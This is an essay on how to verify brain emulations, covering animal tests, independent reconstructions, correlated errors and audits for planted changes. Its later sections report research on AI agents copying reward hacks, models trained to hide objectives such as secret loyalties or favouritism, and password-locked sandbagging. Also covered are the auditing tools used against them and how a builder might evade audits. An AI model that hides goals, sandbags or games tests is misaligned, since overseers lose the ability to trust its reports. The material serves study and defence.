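The next stage could use pieces of real tissue. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes training software to predict the behavior of synapses and cells from images that show their molecules as well as their shapes. The software would give a range for each property, so testers could check whether, for example, its 90 percent ranges contain the true value about 90 percent of the time. The tests would cover synapses, cells and circuits, use drugs and other interventions that weren't in the training data, and be registered in advance.

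Kording and colleagues suggest starting with the retina, where experimenters can control the incoming light and record the outgoing signals. They say the programme fails if the approach doesn't work even there. To train the software, they need many tissue samples with both measured responses and imaged molecules, but no adequate collection exists.

### From worm to human

With a whole animal, testers can also examine behaviour, and each larger brain would let them examine something new. The neuron counts and animal abilities in this table come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

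| Species | Neurons | What testers could newly examine |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Learning to link a smell with food or harm |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | A vertebrate brain; learned preferences for companions |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Memories of fights and failed courtship; individual habits, such as tending to turn left |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A mammal's cortex; memory for places; social rank; temperament, such as anxiety |
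| Human | About 86 billion | Language, moral views and self-report |

The worm is the best animal for finding out how much biological detail an emulation needs, because researchers can hope to measure nearly everything in it. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm connected 136 neurons to a simulated body and reproduced the worm's zigzag movement. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides. Worms are a poor test of whether an emulation copies an individual, however. Up to half of their synaptic connections can differ between worms, but the animals show so little individuality that an emulation of the wrong worm might pass.

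Researchers have used a simplified model of a larval zebrafish's visual circuits to control a robot, which held its position in moving water by sight alone. They have also mapped the wiring and recorded the activity of one whole young fish. But they usually record whole brains in larvae five or six days old, whose memory and individuality are still limited. Shoaling begins at about nine or ten days, and ordinary larvae become harder to image after the first week or two.

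Work on the fly has gone further. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Minnick and colleagues based their model on a female's wiring. Before putting the model in a body, they chose 15 pathways with known roles and wrote down what would count as success for each. They also required each effect to disappear when they shuffled the wiring. Seven pathways passed. Some failures pointed to specific omissions. For example, an escape signal didn't reach its motor neuron until the team added a connection by hand to stand in for an electrical junction.

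The simulated fly also learned to avoid an odour that it had previously approached. At first, any odour activated about 68 percent of the cells that store smell memories, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly. The team had to reduce the output of one class of neuron to 15 percent of its original strength before the learning depended properly on the odour. The simulated fly formed this memory itself and did not get it from the original fly. Mineault had written "we have not uploaded flies" the month before, about other fly simulations.

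Researchers have mapped one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, after recording some 75,000 of the neurons in it. Larger projects aim to map ten, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The builders of a mouse emulation would still have to infer much of the brain's function from its structure, because nobody can record the whole brain.

That makes the mouse especially useful for testing a builder's guesses. In a fish, the builder could adjust its model to match recordings of most of the brain, so a good result might show little about how well it guesses. Testers could make the fish a better rehearsal by giving the builder only the kinds of recording a human patient could provide.

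*CerebroSim* (2026) describes a human-scale simulation with about 100 trillion synapses. Like the Fudan University model of 2024, the simulation takes its connections partly from MRI, so it isn't a copy of anyone's brain. Its connections also don't change with experience.

### Asking an emulated mouse to remember a secret

The Memory Decoding Challenge, which Carboncopies helps to run, is a prize for part of what an emulation would need to do. It offers $100,000 to the first person to read a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. The prize was still unclaimed in December 2025, although the organisers had just given four papers $25,000 each for progress towards it. Researchers disagree about what counts as non-trivial, and about whether an entrant must also reconstruct the circuits that the animal uses to read the memory.

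A running emulation would avoid the second disagreement, because testers could watch what it did. Suppose a laboratory has 50 mice and a maze with eight arms. It trains 40 of the mice to find food in one arm, chosen at random for each mouse, and lets the other ten explore the maze without food. It keeps the list of arms secret, scans the brains and sends the scans to the builder. Another team, which also hasn't seen the list, puts each emulation in a virtual copy of the maze and records which arm it enters first. The virtual maze must contain no food before that choice, or the emulation could learn the correct arm there instead of remembering it.

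If the emulations of the 40 trained mice guessed, about 5 would choose the correct arm. If living mice remember their arm 90 percent of the time, about 36 faithful emulations should choose correctly. A score of 20 would be far too high for luck, and would show that some of the memories had survived but that the emulations had lost a lot. A perfect 40 would be slightly suspicious, because 40 faithful emulations would all choose correctly only about 1.5 percent of the time. The builder might have read the answers from the scans and made the emulations follow them.

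The ten untrained mice are included to test for invented memories. Their emulations should wander as untrained mice do. If the emulations head straight for one arm, the builder may have filled gaps in the scans with memories typical of laboratory mice.

The laboratory could test learning and temperament as well as memory. Before the scans, it could move the food several times and record how quickly each mouse adapted, then repeat this with the emulations to test whether they learn at the same rate. It could also time how long each mouse hesitates before crossing an open space. A timid mouse is the nearest animal equivalent of the wary nurse, and an honest builder's guesses would tend to make its emulation bolder. The laboratory should therefore include some unusually timid and bold mice, and see whether testers can match each emulation to the right animal from its behaviour.

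These extra measurements would also make imitation harder. A builder that could read the secret from the scan might give it to an imitation, as it might with the nurse's buried coin. But the builder would also have to reproduce how that mouse learned and how it behaved when frightened.

### What 300 clean trials would establish

Suppose the builder eventually emulates 300 mice and every one passes. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that would still give such a run at least 5 percent of the time comes from

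(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,  so *p* ≈ 0.01

People could therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below about 1 percent. When many trials are run without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 mice. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

This limit covers only failures that the tests can detect. If the tests catch half of all bad emulations, 300 passes would allow a true failure rate of about 2 percent. Testing one emulation 300 times wouldn't count as 300 trials, because it would show nothing about how the builder handled another brain.

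The calculation also assumes that the next brain resembles the 300 already tested, but a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Suppose emulations fail because of rare, independent faults that are equally common per neuron in both species. If 1 percent of mouse emulations contained such a fault, the average human emulation would contain about 12. This isn't a forecast, because a fault that ruins a mouse emulation might matter less in a larger brain. But a method could produce 300 faultless mouse emulations and still put serious faults in nearly every human one.

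Brains also differ in more than size. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study in which neurons in macaque cortex received two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than those in mice. If human neurons are like those of macaques, a builder that filled gaps using a rule learned from mice could give a patient far too many connections. Success with flies might be even less informative, because a builder could do well by knowing what a typical fly is like. Mineault notes that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring drives much of what they do, whereas learning matters more in mammalian cortex.

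Robotics researchers face a related problem with world models, AI systems that generate video of what would happen if a robot or car took a particular action. Developers have begun to test driving software inside them. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer et al., 2026) proposes five levels of evidence for trusting such tests. The generated world must look plausible and respond to actions. Developers must state the conditions in which the world model is valid, and it must give no results outside them. Testers must be able to tell the world model's failures from those of the driving software, and the test results must predict what happens on real roads. Of the two driving world models the paper compares, the one that produced better-looking video was worse at following commanded actions.

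For emulation, this approach would require the builder to state which species, brain sizes, ages and kinds of tissue damage its trials had covered. The first human patient would fall outside that range. Oefinger and colleagues also point out that robots' world models have no general, reliable way to detect unfamiliar conditions. A brain emulator might similarly fail to detect that a patient was unusual in a way that mattered.

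The 1 percent limit would mean almost nothing if the builder were dishonest, because the builder could recognise the mice by their neuron counts, copy all 300 faithfully and then alter the nurse's emulation.

The builder would find it harder to recognise trials with human donors. People could agree to extensive testing while alive and donate their brains after death, and the clinic could mix their scans with those of paying patients. If the builder couldn't tell the two groups apart, and donors and patients were otherwise similar, clean results from donors would be good evidence about the next patient. But running 300 donor emulations might mean creating 300 people just to test a method. The clinic could run only a few and check the rest against withheld images, but most would then go untested as whole minds.

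### What animals cannot test

Tests on a timid mouse can show that caution survives emulation, but the nurse's distrust of officials also involves a belief that people should report concealed errors, even if they suffer for it. No animal is known to have an equivalent belief. An emulation method might preserve fear, social rank and memory for places in every mouse and still damage whatever lets a person act on a principle.

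Language presents a similar problem. Zanichelli and colleagues describe recordings from three people in which single neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded selectively to the meanings of words. Even a perfect mouse emulation wouldn't show whether the builder can reproduce that kind of coding. An emulated person might also notice and report that a memory felt unfamiliar or that a familiar word had lost its meaning. Such reports can be wrong, but they are an important warning that testers can't get from a mouse.

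Rehearsals on laboratory mice also can't test whether a builder can recover the nurse's memory of something that happened 40 years ago, because the mice usually live for only two or three years.

Human tissue removed during surgery could help with a small part of this. Researchers can keep slices alive long enough to measure how cells and synapses respond. They could then scan the same slices and ask the builder to predict the measurements from the scans, which would show whether rules learned from mice also work for human cells. But a slice can't speak or hold a moral view, so the first direct test of whether the method preserves speech or moral views would be an emulation of a whole person.

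## Independent reconstruction and cross-checking

Rehearsals test the builder on somebody else's brain. If the clinic has access to more than one builder, it can also test the work on the nurse's own scan by having a second builder reconstruct her brain from the same images and comparing the two results. People would only have to find where the reconstructions differ and look at the tissue there, without needing to understand how either builder worked.

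### Fixing the scan and comparing the maps

Every builder has to work from the same data, and nobody should be able to change the data later. A cryptographic hash function helps with both. It turns a file of any length into a short number, often 256 bits, that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint. If the microscope's own computer fingerprints each image as it records it, and the clinic publishes the fingerprints immediately, a court could confirm years later that it had the original scan.

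Scans of even small mammalian brains can reach exabytes (millions of terabytes), according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so most checkers would hold only part of one. Fingerprinting the scan in small blocks would let them verify that part. A superintelligence might find a weakness in the hash function that produces the fingerprints, which is a reason to keep full copies where no builder can reach them. A matching fingerprint shows only that the images haven't changed since the original fingerprint was computed, so a builder that ran the microscope could alter an image before then.

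The clinic would then give the scan to builders with different designs and training data, and keep them apart. Each would publish a fingerprint of its finished reconstruction before any builder revealed its reconstruction, so none could adjust its work to match another's.

Brain emulations are chaotic, so no one can match two of them moment by moment as they run. The clinic would instead compare their wiring maps and parameters. Both maps come from the same images, so software can pair neurons by position, then check which two cells each synapse connects and each builder's estimate of its strength. Even if two excellent builders each connected only one synapse in 1,000 to the wrong cell, independently, they would disagree about roughly two billion synapses in every trillion.

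People couldn't examine two billion places, but they could re-image a random sample, along with the places where a disagreement seems most likely to affect behaviour. Sometimes the tissue would show that one builder was right, and when it didn't settle the matter, the clinic would learn that the value was a guess. The clinic could also check whether one builder's values tend to be higher. If two builders disagreed about the strength of 10,000 synapses in circuits for fear, random differences would put the first builder's value higher about 5,000 times, give or take 50. A count of 5,600 would need an explanation, though it might be a harmless one, such as a difference in how the two convert a synapse's size into a strength.

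### How much honest reconstructions differ

To judge a disagreement rate, the clinic would need to know what rate is normal. Two comparisons in flies are useful here, one between different brains and one between repeated tracings of the same brain.

*Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compares a complete map of one fly's brain, FlyWire, with a partial map of another's, the hemibrain. It groups neurons into types and checks whether a connection between two types in one map also appears in the other.

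| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Connections in the hemibrain that also appear in FlyWire | 53% |
| Connections on one side of the FlyWire brain that also appear on the other side | 59–61% |
| Connections of more than ten synapses that appear again elsewhere | Over 90% |
| A 30-synapse hemibrain connection, as found in FlyWire | 29 synapses on average, but fewer than 13 in a quarter of cases |

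Some of these differences are real. One side of the FlyWire brain has a 34-synapse connection missing from the other side and from the hemibrain. FlyWire also has about 2,600 Kenyon cells on each side, while the hemibrain has 1,917. Other differences come from the mapping. Schlegel and colleagues simulated the effect of missed and falsely detected synapses and concluded that a difference of 30 percent or less in a connection's strength may come entirely from such errors.

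For the same tissue, agreement can look much better. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) proofread 826 finished FlyWire neurons again. The old and new versions scored 99.2 percent for overlap by volume, on a measure that penalises both missing and extra material. But most of the places where a fly neuron receives signals are on thin twigs with little volume. Only 44.7 percent of the receiving sides of synapses in FlyWire belong to a proofread neuron, so two versions of a cell can overlap almost perfectly while both lack many of its inputs.

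The second round also started from the first round's result, so it was closer to correcting a reconstruction than to making a new one. *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation* describes a slightly stricter procedure for 113 visual neurons, in which two proofreaders each worked closely through half of the cells and then swapped. For the nurse, the second builder should start from the raw images.

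Two honest reconstructions of the nurse's scan should agree far more closely than maps of two different people. If they agreed on only 53 percent of connections, at least one builder would probably have taken much of its map from somewhere other than her scan. Agreement on strong connections would be weak evidence that both builders used the scan, at least in flies, because more than 90 percent of strong connections match even between different flies. Agreement on weak connections would be stronger evidence, although those connections are also the hardest to trace.

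Builders that use knowledge of typical brains may also make the same unnecessary correction. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* describes a visual neuron that occurs once on each side of a female fly's brain but only on one side of a male's, probably because of a mistake in development. Two builders that use symmetry as a guide might both add the missing cell to their maps of the male's brain, and the maps would then agree on the error.

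### What two checks are worth together

Suppose a fault has a 10 percent chance of slipping past each of two checks. If the checks fail independently, both will miss it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. But some faults are harder to spot than others, and a fault that escapes one check is often likelier to escape the other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the two miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the misses, then

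P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If each check misses 10 percent of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4 percent. Out of 1,000 faults, the first check would miss 100. An independent second check would catch 90 of those, but the correlated one would catch only 36.

Accuracy matters as well as independence. Halving the correlation to 0.3 would lower the joint miss rate from 6.4 to 3.7 percent, while halving both miss rates and keeping the correlation at 0.6 would lower it to 3.1 percent. A clinic that chose a mediocre second builder because it was very different from the first could end up worse off.

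The clinic could estimate the correlation between the builders' errors from regions of the nurse's brain that an independent laboratory had imaged at full resolution. Suppose two builders each got 300 of 10,000 withheld synapses wrong. If their errors were independent, they would share about 300 × 300 / 10,000 = 9 of them. Finding 120 shared errors would mean a correlation of about 0.38. This method works only if errors are fairly common. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software. If each builder made one error per million synapses, independent errors would coincide about once in a trillion synapses, and nobody could withhold and check enough tissue to confirm that rate.

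### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Engineers once hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

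Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Four students had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson didn't think the instructions were to blame, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

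Programs written separately by AI systems can also fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and got 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Agents running models from different companies made this mistake, in three programming languages.

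Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419 times. Voting had removed nearly all the failures that occurred in only one program and left the shared ones. In a broader test on 224 programming problems, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that groups of three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and groups written by a single model achieved less than 30 percent.

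The clinic should therefore expect a second builder to help, but by less than simple multiplication suggests. It also has an advantage over these programs, because it can examine the tissue whenever the builders disagree, and one correct builder is enough to prompt that check. A missile system has to act at once, so it follows the majority even when the minority is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* shows how much checking disagreements could help. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly and the best single model answered 90.5 percent, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent.

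Both experiments scored the programs against a thoroughly tested reference program, but the clinic has no reference version of the nurse's brain. If every builder makes the same mistake, it will go unnoticed.

### How similar AI systems' mistakes are

Builders from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. The clinic would need to know what each builder had learned from,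 as well as who made it.

More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. It also found that AI judges favour models that make mistakes like their own. One judge marked a smaller model from its own family as correct on 71 percent of questions and an outside model on 67 percent, although the outside model had scored ten percentage points higher on a multiple-choice version with known answers.

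Better builders can still miss fewer faults between them. Two checks that each miss 1 percent of faults, with a correlation of 0.9, jointly miss about 0.9 percent, compared with 6.4 percent in the earlier example. But the second check would add almost nothing to the first.

Adding more checkers has a similar limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (2026)*, the errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth:

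*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges of this kind would never raise the result above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent.

Gorbett and colleagues tested how often two models both accept a false statement, and found that choosing models from different families reduced these shared errors only slightly, if at all. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, the rate was slightly higher for mixed pairs.

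Gorbett and colleagues also show how to prove that models share some errors without knowing the right answers. A model that accepts both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72" must be wrong about one of them, and two models that accept both statements share an error. The clinic could similarly give every builder a block of the nurse's tissue twice, once as a mirror image. A builder that traced a fibre differently the second time would have made at least one mistake. But a builder that made the same mistake both times would pass, and better builders would presumably be more consistent.

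### A change that the source code doesn't reveal

Deliberate changes are a problem as well as honest mistakes. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how to hide such a change from anyone who reads the program. A compiler translates the source code that people write and read into the machine code that a computer runs. It is itself a program with source code, and programmers usually use the old version of a compiler to translate the new one.

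Thompson altered a compiler so that when it translated the program that checks passwords at login, that program would also accept a secret password he had chosen. When it translated a compiler, it inserted the code for this trick, along with the code that would insert both into the next compiler. Thompson could then remove every trace from the source code. Anyone who read it would find nothing wrong, but each new compiler would still contain both tricks.

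Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for hidden changes in a compiler. The tester translates the source code S of the suspect compiler A with an unrelated compiler T, producing a compiler B. B's machine code differs from A's because T translates in its own way, but B should do the same job. The tester then translates S again with B, producing C. If A came from S, and translation always gives the same result for the same input, C should be identical to A, bit for bit. A hidden change in A would cause a mismatch unless T contained the same change.

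T can be slow and can even contain hidden changes, as long as none of them would make C match a corrupted A. This is encouraging for the clinic, because the second builder could expose an alteration by the first just by leaving it out, even if the second builder weren't trustworthy in other ways.

Two untampered compilations can match exactly, but two untampered reconstructions of the same brain will differ in billions of places, so a small deliberate change could pass for an ordinary difference. Only the final step, when software turns the finished map and parameters into a running emulation, has an exact answer. For that step, the clinic could use something close to Wheeler's method. It would load the same map and starting state into two separately written programs, advance each by one small time step, and compare every neuron. The clinic could allow for tiny rounding differences, since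 one step is too short for chaos to amplify them much. This would detect a change hidden in the software, but it would miss an altered map because both programs would run it identically.

Thompson's trick also shows why the builders' history matters. If one AI system had helped to train all the builders, or had written the tracing software they all used, it could have passed the same hidden change to each of them.

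### Copying and collusion

Keeping the builders apart would also prevent them from learning to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time, but 94 percent cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw them in the shared record still cheated.

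One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test every time, so not all AI systems behave this way. Warnings from honest agents also helped. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But in another experiment, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning once the cheat had been accepted into the record.

The agents in these experiments copied a solution that worked, whereas colluding builders would have to want the same false result and expect the others to support it. They might manage this without exchanging a message, and then neither isolation nor fingerprints could prevent it. For example, if the scan doesn't determine a setting, two builders that both prefer patients to be trusting could each choose the more trusting option, and their maps would agree.

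The clinic could at least avoid encouraging it. One sentence in Vaid's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. If the clinic accepted whatever the builders agreed on, each builder would have a reason to predict the others' answers, and the easiest answer to predict is usually the typical one. The clinic would do better to reward builders for differences that the tissue later confirms. Even a builder that wanted to alter the nurse might then report another builder's alterations, unless it valued the shared result more than the reward.

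### When every builder has the same faulty scan

If a fold in the tissue hides a synapse from the scan, every builder has to guess at it. Sharing and fingerprinting the scan would preserve the fault, and different designs wouldn't help if the builders had all learned from similar brains. They would all fill the gap with typical tissue, so their errors there would be almost perfectly correlated. In the earlier arithmetic, a correlation of 1 leaves the joint miss rate at 10 percent, no better than a single check. The same applies to chemistry that the scan never recorded. Every builder might make the nurse a little more trusting than she is, and the clinic would see the emulations agree closely despite the error.

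Builders with deliberately different priors could reveal some of these guesses. Suppose one had learned mainly from unusually wary donors and another from unusually trusting ones. The two should still agree wherever the scan determined the answer, so if they differed, each in the direction of its own donors, the clinic would know that the nurse's character was coming from the prior. However, each builder would have less data to learn from, so both might be less accurate. The comparison would also reveal only gaps where the two groups of donors differed, and filling those gaps correctly would still require a new measurement of the tissue.

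### Checking samples with weaker tools

A second superintelligent builder may be as hard to trust as the first. People might prefer a much simpler program, too limited to plan a deception, that they had trained themselves on data they had collected. They could use it to answer small questions, such as whether two pieces of axon belong to the same neuron.

Such a tool would make more mistakes than the builder, so many of the joins it flagged would be correct. Kim and colleagues found this problem with AI judges, which marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answers were wrong, and so underrated models more accurate than themselves. But the number of flagged joins could still show that a circuit was unusual. Suppose the tool misjudges 5 percent of joins, which was Gemma's error rate on split errors in the proofreading tests, while an honest builder is almost always right. In a sample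 of 10,000 joins from a circuit, the tool would flag about 500, give or take 22. If the builder had deliberately changed 2 percent of those joins, the tool would flag about 680. People wouldn't know which of the flagged joins were wrong, but they would know to examine that circuit.

The comparison has to be with equally difficult tissue, because blurred images might also cause extra objections. A builder that knew the tool well could also make its changes where the tool was likely to agree with it. The clinic could keep the tool secret or use several tools, though a superintelligence might guess how they behave. The tool couldn't check properties that the images don't show, such as how strongly a receptor responds.

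Sampling also works only against widespread changes. If a builder altered 1,000 synapses out of a trillion, a random check of a million would have about one chance in 1,000 of including any of them. A second full reconstruction would differ from the first at all 1,000, provided the second builder measured those synapses correctly and did not alter them too. But those differences would be mixed in with two billion unintentional ones.

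## Searching a finished emulation for hidden changes

Auditors might be more likely to find those 1,000 synapses if they ran the emulation and looked for what the synapses do. Suppose the builder has made the emulated nurse trust the builder's documents but left her otherwise as wary as before. An auditor could test the living nurse with such documents only a few times before she noticed the pattern and became suspicious of the auditor.

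Auditors could save an emulation's complete state just before an official hands the emulated woman a document to sign. They could run the scene, restore the saved state, and run the scene again with the builder's name on the letterhead, reading the activity of every simulated neuron both times. They could also silence a circuit and replay the scene to see whether she still signs. Nobody can read or silence neurons throughout a living human brain, or return such a brain to an earlier state.

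One pair of runs would prove little, because noise in her simulated cells might change her decision regardless of whose document it is. If she signs 10 percent of a hospital's documents and 14 percent of the builder's, auditors would need about 1,000 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the emulation is conscious, the audit would put someone through about 2,000 tense moments and erase each one.

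Short replays would also miss slow changes. A builder could make the nurse's distrust fade over her first year as an emulation, perhaps through a slight bias in how her synapses change with use. Auditors could simulate that year in about nine hours by running her at 1,000 times real time. But she would need a simulated world to spend the year in, and the auditors would then have to decide what to do with the person who had lived through it.

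### Tracing a choice and hunting for a failure

Auditors could use interpretability to look for the processes behind a choice, and adversarial testing to look for situations in which the emulation behaves differently from the person.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research on AI models, describes several tools that auditors might adapt. One is the probe, a small program that learns to detect something from a network's internal activity. A probe might detect from the nurse's simulated neurons whether she is reading a document from the builder. That alone would be little evidence of a hidden change, because any careful reader notices the name on a letterhead, and a probe can find information that the network never uses in its decision.

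A stronger test is to silence the neurons that represent the builder. If the nurse became wary again, auditors would know that her trust depended on who wrote the document. They still wouldn't know whether anyone had planted that trust, because the builder's staff may have treated her well before the scan. The auditors could look for memories that would explain it, and be more suspicious if they found none.

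Adversarial testing doesn't require anyone to understand the emulation's circuits, but there are far too many situations to try them all. If a secret five-word phrase made the nurse compliant, and the builder chose the words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10²⁰ possible phrases. Testing them all at a million a second would take about three million years. So auditors would want to use interpretability to decide where to look, and adversarial tests to confirm what they found.

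Auditors would also need to know what the real nurse would have done. In most situations nobody knows, so they would have to rely on comparisons, such as giving the emulation two identical contracts from different senders.

### Audits of AI models with planted secrets

No one can audit a human emulation yet, so the nearest evidence comes from language models in which researchers have hidden something. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in how it was graded, then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective searched for it, and three found it.

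One technique from the experiment makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. A model that has learned to keep a secret when writing as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else.

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a test they could repeat many times, so they replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. They then trained the models not to confess. The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. It had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

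| What the investigator could use, besides ordinary conversation | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Making it write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of its replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing its internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Without the second model, they worked no better than ordinary conversation. Every model in the benchmark had something hidden, so these figures don't measure how often the investigator would have wrongly flagged a model with nothing hidden.

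Pushing the models towards honesty did harm because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads. Auditors who stimulated an emulated person's brain to make her more candid might have the same problem.

Tools that read internal activity helped with some models. One model criticised laws on AI but otherwise behaved normally. The investigator identified this in only 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 with a tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable topics, because the tool kept detecting AI regulation and the investigator began to ask about it. It succeeded in 14 with another tool that describes internal activity in plain language. In other cases, a tool pointed almost directly at the behaviour, but the investigator still failed to guess it.

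The closest case to the nurse's selective trust is a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, and reading the model's internal activity didn't help. When the investigator had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated such users, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

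The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. They taught some models their behaviour through documents that described it and others through sample conversations that demonstrated it, and they used a weaker and a stronger method of training models not to confess. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with the easiest combination, documents and the weaker method, and 22.2 percent with the hardest. On the hardest models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over conversation, and most lowered it.

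A builder with a copy of the auditors' tools could similarly adjust an emulation until the tools found nothing, which is another reason to keep some tools secret.

### When the innocent look guilty

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could also identify models that were not sandbagging. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three had harmless oddities, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives.

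The auditors spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes on the models' internal activity. They wrongly concluded that all three normal models were sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so they were right about only one of the five models. A probe did detect deception in one sandbagger, but the harmless oddities also set off the probes. The auditors then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and got two of the five right, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from guessing.

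The scores come from one team's work on a handful of models, so they are a rough guide. But people have at least as many oddities as these models. The real nurse might sign anything her old ward sister gives her, for reasons she has never told anyone. An auditor who found this habit in her emulation might report it as tampering, and a clinic that "repaired" it would alter her.

### How a person differs from a language model

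AI companies don't understand their models' inner workings either. Barez and colleagues point out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. But developers do know what data they trained the model on, and auditors can exploit that. A model that learned its behaviour from documents may produce similar passages when it continues raw text. If a builder changed the nurse's synapses directly, there would be no documents for her to recite.

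The emulated nurse also wouldn't know that she had a secret. She would sincerely believe she trusted the builder for good reasons, so questioning her would produce no confession and a probe would detect no deception. By contrast, Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often confessed before they were trained not to, which suggests they knew about their hidden behaviours.

Auditors of emulations have one potential advantage in that every emulation is supposed to match an original. Comparing an altered AI model with the original is called model diffing. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard tests detect only what their designers thought to look for, while a comparison can reveal unexpected differences. They also found that having a language model describe the differences in behaviour worked about as well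 as one method that reads the models' internal activity.

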